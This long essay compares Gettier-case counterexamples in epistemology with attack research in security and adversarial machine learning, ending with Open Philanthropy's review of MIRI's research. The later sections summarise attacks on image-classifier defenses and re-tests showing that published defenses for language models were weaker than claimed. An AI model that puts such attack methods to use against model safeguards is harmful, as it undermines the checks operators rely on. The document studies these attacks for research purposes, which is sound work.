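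Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) refuted the second claim with two cases. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket, though he has never counted them. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

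The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that people can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is in believing that Jones will get the job. The second is that someone who correctly deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is also justified in believing the conclusion.

Goldman (1967) noted that Bertrand Russell had made essentially the same point as Gettier in 1912. Russell described a man who correctly believes that the late Prime Minister's name began with a B, but only because he thinks the Prime Minister was Balfour, when it was Campbell-Bannerman. Russell's example did not lead to a comparable search for repairs. Gettier was responding to explicit definitions that A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm had published in the 1950s.

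### Four repairs

Smith reasons from a false belief, so an obvious repair was to forbid false premises, as Michael Clark proposed within months. He required a person's grounds to be true, along with the grounds for those grounds, and so on, to cover cases where the mistake is further back. Suppose Brown, who is usually reliable, tells Smith that Jones owns a Ford. Brown has mixed Jones up with someone else, but Jones happens to own one. Smith's grounds are true, since Brown did say so and is usually reliable, but Brown's own grounds are bad.

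Clark's condition is too strict. A detective with ten independent pieces of evidence against a suspect can know that the suspect is guilty even if one of the ten is false. Clark could have required only the essential grounds to be true, but then he would have had to define "essential".

Goldman suggested that someone knows an empirical fact only if the fact is causally connected to the belief in an appropriate way. The coins in Smith's pocket had no part in causing his belief, so his belief isn't knowledge. Goldman specified "appropriate" because some causes are the wrong kind. A man might fall downstairs and hit his head, and the blow might happen to scramble his brain in a way that makes him believe he fell. Goldman gave standard examples of suitable connections and left the details to science.

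The fake-barn case threatens this repair. A driver passes through a region with three barn façades for every real barn, and nobody can tell them apart from the road. The driver happens to look at a real barn and believes it is a barn. The barn causes the belief through ordinary eyesight, and the driver doesn't seem to rely on any false premise. But the same belief would have been false about most of the other "barns" nearby, so most epistemologists denied that this was knowledge. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) replaced the causal requirement with a test of whether a reliable mechanism had produced the belief, including whether that mechanism would have avoided error in relevant alternative situations.

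Other philosophers proposed that knowledge is justified true belief with no defeaters. A defeater is a truth that would undermine the person's justification if they learned it. For Smith, the defeater is that Jones won't get the job, and for the driver, that most of the local barns are façades. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson showed in 1969 that a simple version of this condition rules out some real knowledge. In their example, a man sees Tom steal a library book. Unknown to him, Tom's mother has said that Tom was far away and that his twin brother was in the library. Learning what she said would undermine the man's justification. But she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin, so her statement shouldn't keep him from knowing that Tom stole the book. Defenders of the condition then had to separate misleading defeaters from genuine ones.

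In 1981 Robert Nozick replaced justification with two conditions about what the person would believe in other circumstances: if *p* were false, *S* would not believe it, and if *p* were true, *S* would believe it. He described a belief that meets both conditions as tracking the truth. Smith's belief doesn't, because he would still believe that the successful candidate had ten coins if he had only nine in his own pocket.

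Nozick himself supplied a case against the simple version. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would believe it anyway. But she can see him, so she does know. Nozick therefore tied the conditions to the method the person uses:

1. *p* is true.
2. *S* believes *p* by using method *M*.
3. If *p* were false and *S* used *M* to find out whether *p*, *S* would not come to believe *p* that way.
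4. If *p* were true and *S* used *M* to find out whether *p*, *S* would come to believe *p* that way.

Nozick also needed a clause for people who use several methods at once. Saul Kripke then changed the barn case so that none of the façades was red. A driver sees a red barn. If there weren't a red barn there, the driver wouldn't think there was, because any façade in its place would be another color. But if there weren't a barn there at all, there might be a white façade, and the driver would still think it was a barn. On Nozick's conditions, the driver knows that there is a red barn but doesn't know that there is a barn. Nozick had already accepted that people can know something without knowing everything that obviously follows from it, but many critics found this example too implausible to accept.

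Each repair changed the conditions but kept "if and only if", so critics could still object that a definition included cases that weren't knowledge or excluded cases that were. A defender could fix the first problem by adding a condition with "and", and the second by adding an alternative with "or", but fixing one often created the other.

### Zagzebski's recipe

Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that further repairs of the same general type would fail too. Suppose knowledge is true belief plus some property *x*, such as justification or reliability, and suppose *x* makes truth very likely without guaranteeing it. A critic can then proceed as follows:

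1. Describe a false belief that has enough of *x* for knowledge. There must be one, because *x* does not guarantee truth. The belief is false through bad luck.
2. Add some good luck that makes the belief true after all and has nothing to do with *x*.

The belief is now true and has as much of *x* as before, but it is true by accident. In one of Zagzebski's examples, Mary sees a man in a chair across a dim living room and believes that her husband is sitting in the room. She has correctly identified him this way many times. The man is her husband's brother, whom she had strong reason to think was in Australia. Her husband is sitting on the other side of the room, where she hasn't seen him.

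Zagzebski also applied the recipe to the no-defeaters condition. Dr. Jones diagnoses virus X because the patient has all its symptoms and very high antibody levels, and no other known virus fits. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection. Nothing Dr. Jones could reasonably find out counts significantly against the diagnosis. Zagzebski then adds that the patient caught virus X so recently that it hasn't yet affected him. The diagnosis is now true, justified and undefeated, but Dr. Jones doesn't know that the patient has virus X. Counting every possible piece of contrary evidence as a defeater could rule the case out, but then no false belief could pass, and *x* would guarantee truth.

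Zagzebski saw three ways to escape such counterexamples. A philosopher can define *x* so that only true beliefs have it, which makes the separate requirement of truth redundant. Another option is to connect *x* to truth so loosely that knowledge is mostly luck anyway, and accept Gettier's cases as knowledge. The third is to mention luck explicitly in the definition, in addition to *x*.

The recipe shows that no definition in a certain class can succeed, but some of the repairs lie outside that class. No false belief meets Goldman's 1967 condition, because a belief can't have a causal connection with a fact that doesn't exist. A false belief also fails Nozick's third condition, because the person believes *p* while *p* is false. The recipe therefore doesn't work against these definitions, and the barn and grandmother cases were needed to attack them.

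Timothy Williamson gave up the search for a definition. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he treated knowledge as basic and used it to explain other things, such as evidence, which he equated with what a person knows. He described knowing as the most general mental state that a person can have only toward truths. On his view, seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are both ways of knowing. Critics can still look for counterexamples to these claims, and some have asked whether the driver sees that the building is a barn without knowing it. But Gettier's cases don't threaten Williamson's view, because he doesn't have to list conditions that add up to knowledge.

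### What the method leaves out

In *A Paradigm of Philosophy*, an essay first published in 1983, Moulton (2003) criticized philosophers for treating debate between opponents as the only proper way to evaluate ideas. She called this the Adversary Paradigm. She had little objection to debate as one method among many, but thought its dominance restricted what philosophers worked on.

Moulton argued that the method works best on isolated claims, while most claims belong to larger systems of ideas. A critic who attacks one claim has to accept many others for the sake of argument. If the attack succeeds, defenders often patch the argument or find another for the same conclusion, and they rarely abandon the whole system unless somebody offers an alternative. Her description fits the repairs to JTB well. For years philosophers responded to each counterexample by adding another condition, and few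 asked whether knowledge had a definition at all.

Moulton also thought that vague claims avoid refutation too easily. A philosopher can give a few examples, predict that someone will work out the details, and dismiss counterexamples as matters for later. The word "appropriate" in Goldman's "appropriate" causal connection gave his definition some of this protection. Moulton said that philosophers had given up some once-popular programs, such as sense-data theories of perception, perhaps because nobody worked out the details rather than because anyone disproved them. Vague alignment proposals can go unrefuted in the same way.

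Moulton's main example of what gets lost came from ethics. Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. If they may disconnect themselves, then a fetus being a person isn't enough to make abortion wrong. Moulton called the paper excellent and agreed that it works against that argument. But people deciding about an abortion also think about their relationships, their responsibilities and what life the child would have. An imaginary case with all these features and their interactions would be another case of abortion. She concluded that philosophers had largely ignored this reasoning because it was too complex to test by counterexample.

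Moulton's criticism is close to the complaint that builder-breaker review neglects messy techniques. She supported it with examples but did not measure how philosophers spent their time, so it is better evidence of how the neglect could happen than of how much there was. She recommended also asking how an argument fits with other beliefs and what plausible premises would make it a good one.

### When a theory should outweigh a case

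Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, pointed out that philosophers treat counterexamples differently in ethics and epistemology. Many people feel that it would be wrong to punish an innocent person even if this produced the best consequences. Utilitarians usually admit that the case counts against their theory, but few people think it is decisive. Epistemologists, by contrast, rejected dozens of theories of knowledge because each conflicted with an intuition about a case.

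Intuitions can be wrong, and Weatherson noted that people often judge a combination of two events to be more likely than one of the events alone, which is impossible. He proposed judging a philosophical theory by four tests:

- It should agree with most intuitions about cases, especially the strong ones.
- It should not have unacceptable theoretical consequences.
- It should explain an important concept in terms of other important concepts.
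- It should be simple.

JTB does badly on the first test, but Weatherson thought it might do better than its rivals on the other three. He drew a comparison with the discovery that the sun is a star. People once used "star" in a way that excluded the sun, but they were wrong about what the word covered, because any serious classification groups the sun with the other stars. Similarly, he thought it possible, though perhaps not likely, that justified true belief is the only reasonably simple and important relation close to the way people use "know".

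Peter Klein suggested a reply that Weatherson initially found convincing. Gettier's cases may show that justified true belief (JTB) combines two different things. In some cases the belief is justified because of its connection with the truth, and in others the justification and the truth coincide by chance. If so, the JTB theory is less simple than it looks, and the counterexample exposes a flaw in how the theory groups things, in addition to clashing with an intuition. Weatherson thought few of the later counterexamples would support a similar argument.

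Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, described a more formal version of the problem. If *T* is any truth and *J* is any justified belief, however unrelated, then "*T* or *J*" is true because *T* is, and in simple models it is justified because *J* is, so it counts as knowledge under JTB. Gettier's other case has this form. Smith has good evidence for the false claim that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Brown happens to be in Barcelona, although Smith has no idea where he is. Conversely, any justified true belief *p* has the same form, since *p* is equivalent to "*p* or *p*". In these models, then, knowledge as JTB defines it consists of exactly such mixtures, which makes it look like an artificial category. Williamson rejected JTB partly on these grounds, so his case against it doesn't rest entirely on intuitions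 about cases like Smith's.

Williamson still worried about how much philosophers rely on single cases. Mizrahi points out that a counterexample shows only that the theory or some background assumption, such as that intuitions are a good guide to knowledge, is false. If a community keeps forgetting this and permanently abandons a theory after one apparent counterexample, Williamson feared, one mistaken judgment can make it reject a true theory. Even if each of 60 verdicts had an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only about 30%.

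Williamson (2024), in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, compared the repairs to overfitting, in which scientists complicate a model until it fits even the errors in their data. Suppose *y* always equals *x*, and someone measures *y* at 1, 2, 3 and 4 but misreads the last value as 5. The following curve passes through all four points:

*y* = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)/6

At *x* = 10 the curve predicts 94 instead of 10. A straight line would have missed the last point, and that miss might have led someone to check the measurement. Definitions that keep adding "ands" and "ors" can likewise fit a mistaken verdict, and they tend to fail on the next case. Williamson also doubted that anyone could use the word "know" so easily if its meaning were as complicated as the later definitions.

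However, he doubted that a correct definition of knowledge existed, so he did not think philosophers had thrown one away. He thought the damage there came from years of looking for the wrong kind of theory. In other areas, such as vagueness, he thought misleading intuitions could make people reject true theories.

One remedy he has recommended is for philosophers to build models, as scientists do. An astronomer can treat planets as points without claiming that they have no size, so pointing out their size doesn't refute the model. To replace it, someone has to offer a better one. Similarly, a philosopher can learn from a simplified model of knowledge that is false in some details.

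A philosopher with an odd theory could take too much comfort from this. In a review of Timothy Williamson's *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Greco (2025) called Williamson "a paradigmatic bullet biter", known for holding that one hair separates the bald from the rest. But under Weatherson's first test, a theory that contradicts nearly all our judgments about cases fails, however simple it is.

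### Do people agree about the cases?

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that the verdict on a Gettier case might depend on culture. They asked students at Rutgers University about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years. Bob believes that Jill drives an American car. He doesn't know that thieves have taken the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students chose whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes" that Jill drives an American car:

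| Students' background | Really knows | Only believes | Share choosing "really knows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 17 | 49 | 26% |
| East Asian | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| South Asian | 14 | 9 | 61% |

The differences were statistically significant, but the Asian groups had only 23 students each. With a sample that small, a result of 57% is compatible with a true figure from about 37% to 74%. Two replication attempts published in 2015 found no significant cultural difference.

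In a 2017 study by Edouard Machery and colleagues, people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States read Gettier cases alongside a clear case of knowledge and a case of justified false belief. In all four countries, people did not regard some cases of justified true belief as knowledge. A larger study covering 24 sites and 17 languages also found this judgment widespread. Williamson reads the overall trend as showing that philosophers' verdicts on most thought experiments match other people's fairly well, once researchers check that participants have understood the story.

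The usual verdict on the fake-barn case, that the driver lacks knowledge, has had less support. In 2014 David Colaço and three colleagues found that members of the public tended to credit the driver with knowledge, though somewhat less readily than they credited a person in an ordinary case. Adding more façades made no difference. The case had helped to turn epistemologists against the causal theory, which suggests that philosophers can abandon a proposal because of a verdict that many people don't share. The causal theory had other difficulties, though, so they may still have been right to abandon it.

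Agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is correct either. Most people accept that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into a non-heap, which implies that a single grain is a heap. Williamson thinks people everywhere rely on mental shortcuts that sometimes fail, and surveys won't reveal an error that everyone makes. Dismissing Gettier's cases this way still requires identifying the shortcut and showing that people use it, and Williamson knew of no promising attempt to do so.

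### What the cases taught

Philosophers who defend the method can point to a lasting result. Gettier's cases showed that having good reasons and being right are not enough for knowledge if the two coincide only by accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes several epistemologists who hold that knowledge is incompatible with luck, including one who calls this uncontroversial.

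Later work made the idea more precise, because some luck is compatible with knowledge. Someone who walks past an open door and overhears a confession was lucky to get the evidence, but can still know who committed the crime. Smith's luck is different, because his belief was true for reasons unrelated to his evidence. The failed definitions also produced useful distinctions. A philosopher can ask whether a belief came from a reliable process, or whether the person would still hold it if it were false, without treating either test as a definition of knowledge.

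There is also a case for keeping the argument adversarial. *Should We Do Philosophy In Dialogue or Debate?*, an essay on the Institute of Art and Ideas website, accepts that aggressive debate can silence careful reasoning, but argues that discouraging sharp questions makes it easier for prestigious speakers to get away with bad arguments. Gettier's paper partly supports this, since anyone could check in a few minutes whether his case against Ayer and Chisholm worked.

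## Why security and adversarial machine learning reward attacks on clean targets

A successful attack on a computer system is as easy to check as one of Gettier's cases, since anyone can run it. Nobody can check a defense this way, because the next attack might beat it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) pointed out that an attacker needs only one way past a defense, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Breaking a defense therefore gives a researcher a finished result, which building one does not.

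This difference can draw a field toward clean targets without anyone intending it. Like an alignment proposal, a defense is easier to refute when it is precise, because the designers of a vague one can reply that an attack doesn't count. So researchers who want a clear result will attack a precisely stated defense, preferably one with published code. To get a new defense accepted, its designers will state it in a form reviewers already know how to test.

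### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, worked out what follows from the asymmetry. People can observe that a system is insecure, because they can see an attack succeed. They can't observe that it is secure, because that depends on what happens in the future. Two claims about passwords that sound similar therefore differ in whether evidence can refute them:

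- "Random passwords of more than 40 characters are safe from guessing." One such password that an attacker guesses would refute this.
- "Only random passwords of more than 40 characters are safe from guessing." To refute this, someone would have to show that a shorter password is safe, and no observation can do that.

New attacks can add to the list of things people must do for security, but no evidence can take anything off it. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but someone could still guess it tomorrow. Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a breach at one site from affecting the others. But someone who treats this as necessary for 100 accounts, with passwords of moderate strength, has to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorizing the first 1,362 digits of π.

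The builder in Turner's complaint has the same difficulty under ARC's rules, where counterexamples add requirements that experiments can't remove. Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should visibly improve outcomes, so that a lack of improvement would count against it. This is hard to do for rare dangers, since carrying lifeboats, for example, makes no difference to what passengers experience until a ship sinks.

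In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot described a growing view among security researchers that the field publishes too many attack papers. They noted that this view was less formally documented than other complaints and that some researchers disagreed. They thought an attack was most useful when it overturned something people believed. For instance, many researchers had assumed that keeping malicious code out of a program would prevent malicious behavior, until others showed that attackers could misuse the program's own code. Researchers learn much less from breaking a system that everyone already considered insecure.

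### The bounded-change threat model

Research on image classifiers shows how a clean target can shape a field's work. In 2013 researchers reported that a change too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel an image. People call images altered this way adversarial examples. To study them, researchers need a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

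In the standard threat model, the attacker knows everything about the network and starts from an ordinary image. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, and wins if the network then gives the wrong label. A common limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, gave this measure of how badly a network does, where the loss is a number that is higher when the network's answer is worse:

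average over images *x* of ( max over allowed changes of the loss on the changed image )

The measure takes the worst case over changes to each image, then averages across images. A defense that protects half the images gets credit for that half but would fail ARC's criterion. The standard threat model therefore rewards partial solutions, even though it is clean and adversarial.

Carlini and colleagues admitted that the threat model was "highly limited" and did not match real threats well, but defended it because it is well defined and, in principle, computable. They also thought that a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, although passing the test doesn't show that it is safe from them. Searching for the worst case can also reveal failures that random testing misses. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random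 tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

In practice, nobody can compute the measure exactly. A small 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 values, and a limit of 8 allows up to 17 settings for each, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰ changed images. Researchers instead search this space, usually using gradients, which indicate how small changes to the image affect the loss. If the search finds nothing, the network may be robust, or the search may have been too weak.

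### Re-testing published defenses

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all described as resistant to attackers with full knowledge of the network. They left out two defenses that came with proofs and one described as resistant only to attackers who couldn't see inside the network. Seven of the nine relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which made the usual search for damaging images fail without eliminating those images. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on attackers specified for each defense.

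For four of the seven, the original and re-tested figures for accuracy under attack were as follows:

| Defense | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| New encoding of pixel values, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming images before classifying them | Over 60% | 0% |
| Randomly resizing and padding images | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving images toward more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy on a set of small images when the attacker could change each pixel value by about 8 levels, while an undefended network got 95% on the unaltered images. The defense in the table's first row added a new encoding to adversarial training and did worse than adversarial training alone. In this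 case, hostile review favored a messy, partial solution, which survived because its developers had tested it properly and claimed no more than they found.

After this, more researchers tested their defenses against attacks tailored to them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported that the share of defenses tested this way by their designers rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the original claim. Most were no better than having no defense. All but one of the teams that had built the defenses agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply.

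The failure of all thirteen defenses can't be used to estimate how often defenses fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that clearly illustrated a concept and kept only one when two shared an idea. They did report every defense they initially selected, whatever the result. They claimed only that the original tests hadn't shown the underlying techniques to work, not that the techniques were worthless. Their selection rule is some evidence of a preference for clean targets, since a defense that combines many ideas illustrates none of them clearly.

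They also noted that earlier attack papers usually described only the attack that succeeded. Omitting the failed attempts makes defenses look easier to break than they are. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of breaking a flawed defense, twenty attempts will break it about 88% of the time, but readers may hear only about the attempt that worked.

### Defenses with a proof

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the network's answer. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, so it removes the asymmetry between attack and defense for changes of that size. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a well-known analysis of one such method, randomized smoothing, in 2019. It works like this:

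1. Make many copies of an image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Let the network classify each copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

Suppose the most common answer has probability at least *p*₁ and every other answer at most *p*₂. No change shorter than *R* can then alter the result, where

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

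Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a score, measured in standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The formula works because moving the image a short distance barely alters the collection of noisy copies. Moving it by *d* can lower the first score and raise the second by at most *d*/σ each. *R* is the distance at which the two scores could meet.

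If σ is 0.25 and the top answer comes up 99% of the time, *R* is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs used as a standard test for classifiers, and networks usually process each image as about 150,000 values. A change of length 0.58 spread evenly over those values would move each by less than half a level on the 0-to-255 scale. The usual limit of 8 levels per value allows a change about 20 times as long.

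The noise also makes images harder to classify. With σ at 0.25, the network Cohen and his co-authors trained labeled 67% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. For 49% of the images, its answer was correct and guaranteed against changes up to length 0.5. Raising σ to 1 allowed guarantees against larger changes but cut ordinary accuracy to 44%. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rotates the image or replaces it with another, since these changes are usually much longer than *R*.

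### Proofs that missed practical attacks

Cryptographers have much more experience with proofs of this kind. A typical proof shows that anyone who could break a system could, with little extra work, also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who work on cryptography, have criticized how people interpret such proofs. According to Herley and van Oorschot, Koblitz and Menezes pointed out that the results are highly conditional and cover only the attacks in the proof's model.

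They also objected when researchers recommended specific key sizes based on proofs that guarantee almost nothing at those sizes. In extreme cases, the proof showed only that an attack would take at least zero time, or more than a tiny fraction of a second. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, and the proof turns an attack of *t* steps into a solution that takes 2⁶⁰ × *t* steps. The attack must then take at least 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, which a modern computer can do almost instantly.

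Other proofs have left out something that happens in real systems. Researchers attacked a variant of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, that had a proof of security. The proof's model did not include the different ways real programs report errors, and those differences leaked information. Two of the attackers later wrote, with colleagues, that practitioners who take such a proof as an absolute statement of security may lose confidence in the whole approach when an attack appears.

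Herley and van Oorschot accepted that proofs can rule out important classes of attack. A proof also lets people focus their doubts on its assumptions, which makes a real system much easier to analyze. But they warned security researchers against "crypto-envy", because much of security depends on complicated software and human behavior, which cryptographers' methods suit less well. A field that treats proofs as the model of good science may undervalue work on the messier parts of security, even when attackers are more likely to target them.

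### Did the clean problem displace the real one?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most papers on defending against adversarial examples studied "toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern. They cited 70 works that treated resistance to restricted changes as a gain in security. Their own examples of plausible attacks were quite different. In one, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognizes copyrighted video. Viewers want to see the fight and don't mind obvious changes to the picture, so the attacker has no reason to keep the changes small.

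Gilmer and colleagues described five sets of rules for what an attacker may submit. The strictest lets the attacker make only unnoticeable changes to a given input, and the loosest allows any input. The other three allow changes that preserve the input's content, inputs that don't look suspicious, and inputs that carry required content, such as malware that still runs. They asked researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons to describe at least one convincing situation where those rules apply.

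Carlini and colleagues partly answer this by noting that an attacker who is allowed to make any change can also make a small one. But the standard threat model also assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the network, which real attackers often lack. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the model applies to deployed systems, and noted that attackers have other methods.

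Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and universities objected in 2022 that real attackers don't compute gradients. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify an attacker who does. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses their finding to argue against expensive defenses for network intrusion detection software. Outsiders can't see the detection model's gradients, and the model isn't designed to answer their queries.

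*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks, mostly from a public catalog kept by MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. It argues that many carry limited risk, partly because some would not achieve a real attacker's goals, and because academics carried out others without malice, leaving it unclear who else would want to. But criminals don't publish their methods, and victims may never learn how an attacker got in. The lack of known cases of attackers using gradients is a reason to deal with simpler attacks first, but it doesn't show that none do or will.

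None of this proves that the clean problem took effort away from the real one. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged an older literature on spam, malware and intrusion detection with more realistic attackers, and cited a review which found that most work on small changes had developed without close connections to it. But nobody knows what the researchers who studied small changes would have done otherwise. Many had reasons unrelated to security, such as wanting to know why networks and people process images so differently.

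Language models have made it harder to pose a clean problem at all. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of research:

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A wrong label | A "harmful" answer, with no formal definition |
| What the attacker may do | Change each pixel slightly | Write any text, and sometimes alter the model |
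| How researchers measure failure | Accuracy on a fixed set of images | Often by asking another language model to judge |
| Whether others can repeat the test | Usually | Often not, since companies update models without notice |

Two of the four people who wrote this paper, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on the re-tests of image defenses. Rando and colleagues considered even small pixel changes a largely unsolved problem after a decade, and saw little hope of principled defenses for language models while goals and limits remained so vague. Critics of clean problems can reply that ten years of work on this one produced little that carries over to language models. But Rando and colleagues blamed much of the current difficulty on the loss of precise definitions, because without them researchers can't tell whether a new defense is an improvement.

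### What the attacks prevented

The main defense of attack research is that it keeps people from relying on protection they don't have. Without the 2018 re-tests, a developer might have chosen the defense that claimed 80% accuracy over plain adversarial training, which was safer. In 2025, researchers re-tested published defenses for language models and found that many were much weaker than first reported. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, much as in Karl Popper's account of science and Imre Lakatos's account of mathematics.

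Herley and van Oorschot gave password rules as an example of what can happen when nobody attacks a claim. From the late 1970s, experts recommended capital letters, digits and special characters, assuming that users would then choose random-looking strings. For about three decades few people checked this assumption, and organizations put great effort into enforcing the rules. When researchers measured the results, the rules hadn't had the predicted effect.

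Even a checklist of lessons from attacks can create false confidence. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients and cautioned that these might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test, although a defense could show none of the signs and still depend on obfuscated gradients.

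Attacks on image classifiers can be tested by experiment, which is usually not possible for counterexamples to alignment schemes. Tramèr and colleagues could give each team the altered images, and the team could run its own network on them. When ARC's breaker describes a predictor that nobody has built, the builder can only argue about whether it is plausible. The rewards also differ, since ARC's contest paid builders rather than breakers, and entrants therefore had no financial reason to look for easy targets.

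## Open Philanthropy's evaluation of MIRI's formal research, 2016–2017

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked computer scientists and its own advisors to assess the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked mostly on mathematical problems about idealized reasoning. Although the reviewers weren't playing the builder-breaker game, they faced a similar question about how valuable it is to solve a problem on paper when nobody knows whether the solution will apply to real AI systems. MIRI's work mostly failed to impress them, though it should have if experts generally favored clean problems.

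### Highly reliable agent design

MIRI's main program, which it called highly reliable agent design (HRAD), aimed to understand good reasoning and decision-making well enough to build on. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the goal as an architecture that reliably pursues a set of objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined. According to the agenda, this challenge offered more "currently tractable research questions" than the other two MIRI had identified. This is some evidence that MIRI was drawn to problems people can analyze, although it had other reasons for its choice.

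In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described how he and his colleagues chose their problems. They imagined designing an aligned system with practically unlimited hardware, such as a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for obstacles they couldn't overcome even then. They rarely started from a particular disaster they wanted to prevent.

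Logical uncertainty is a good example. Nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰-th decimal digit of π, so it seems reasonable to give a probability of about 1/10 that it is 7. But the standard rules of probability don't allow this, because if *A* implies *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. The axioms of arithmetic have probability 1, so everything they imply must too, including the correct value of that digit. Anyone who followed the rules exactly would have to know the result of every calculation before doing it.

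A theory of logical uncertainty has to relax these rules without losing what makes them useful. MIRI researchers wrote two papers in 2016 that each kept a different part:

- "Inductive Coherence" gave a method that respects logical relationships. If two statements can't both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1, even before anyone knows which is false.
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gave a method that respects observed patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should think a distant digit is as likely to be 3 as 5.

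Soares thought neither paper was compelling on its own. He was interested because the simplest methods for the two goals didn't seem to work together. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues then found a way to achieve both goals, which they called logical induction. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices pass its test if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Like ARC's criterion, this test covers every opponent in a class, but it only limits what traders can gain in the long run.

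Soares used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". He did not expect advanced AI systems to run on logic. But any capable system will have to reason about more than it has time to compute, and he wanted its designers to understand how it does so.

### What the reviewers read and were asked

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to judge what further hires might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, who was one of Open Philanthropy's advisors. The other three were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei.

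| Result | Topic | Internal reviews | Outside reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Systems that reason about themselves | 2 | 1 |
| "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 2 |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 2 |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 2 |
| Logical induction (unpublished) | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 0 |

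Open Philanthropy counted eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, although the outside reviews it lists add up to seven. None of them saw the logical induction result, because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of it and reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. At the end, the advisors and staff met for a day to compare impressions.

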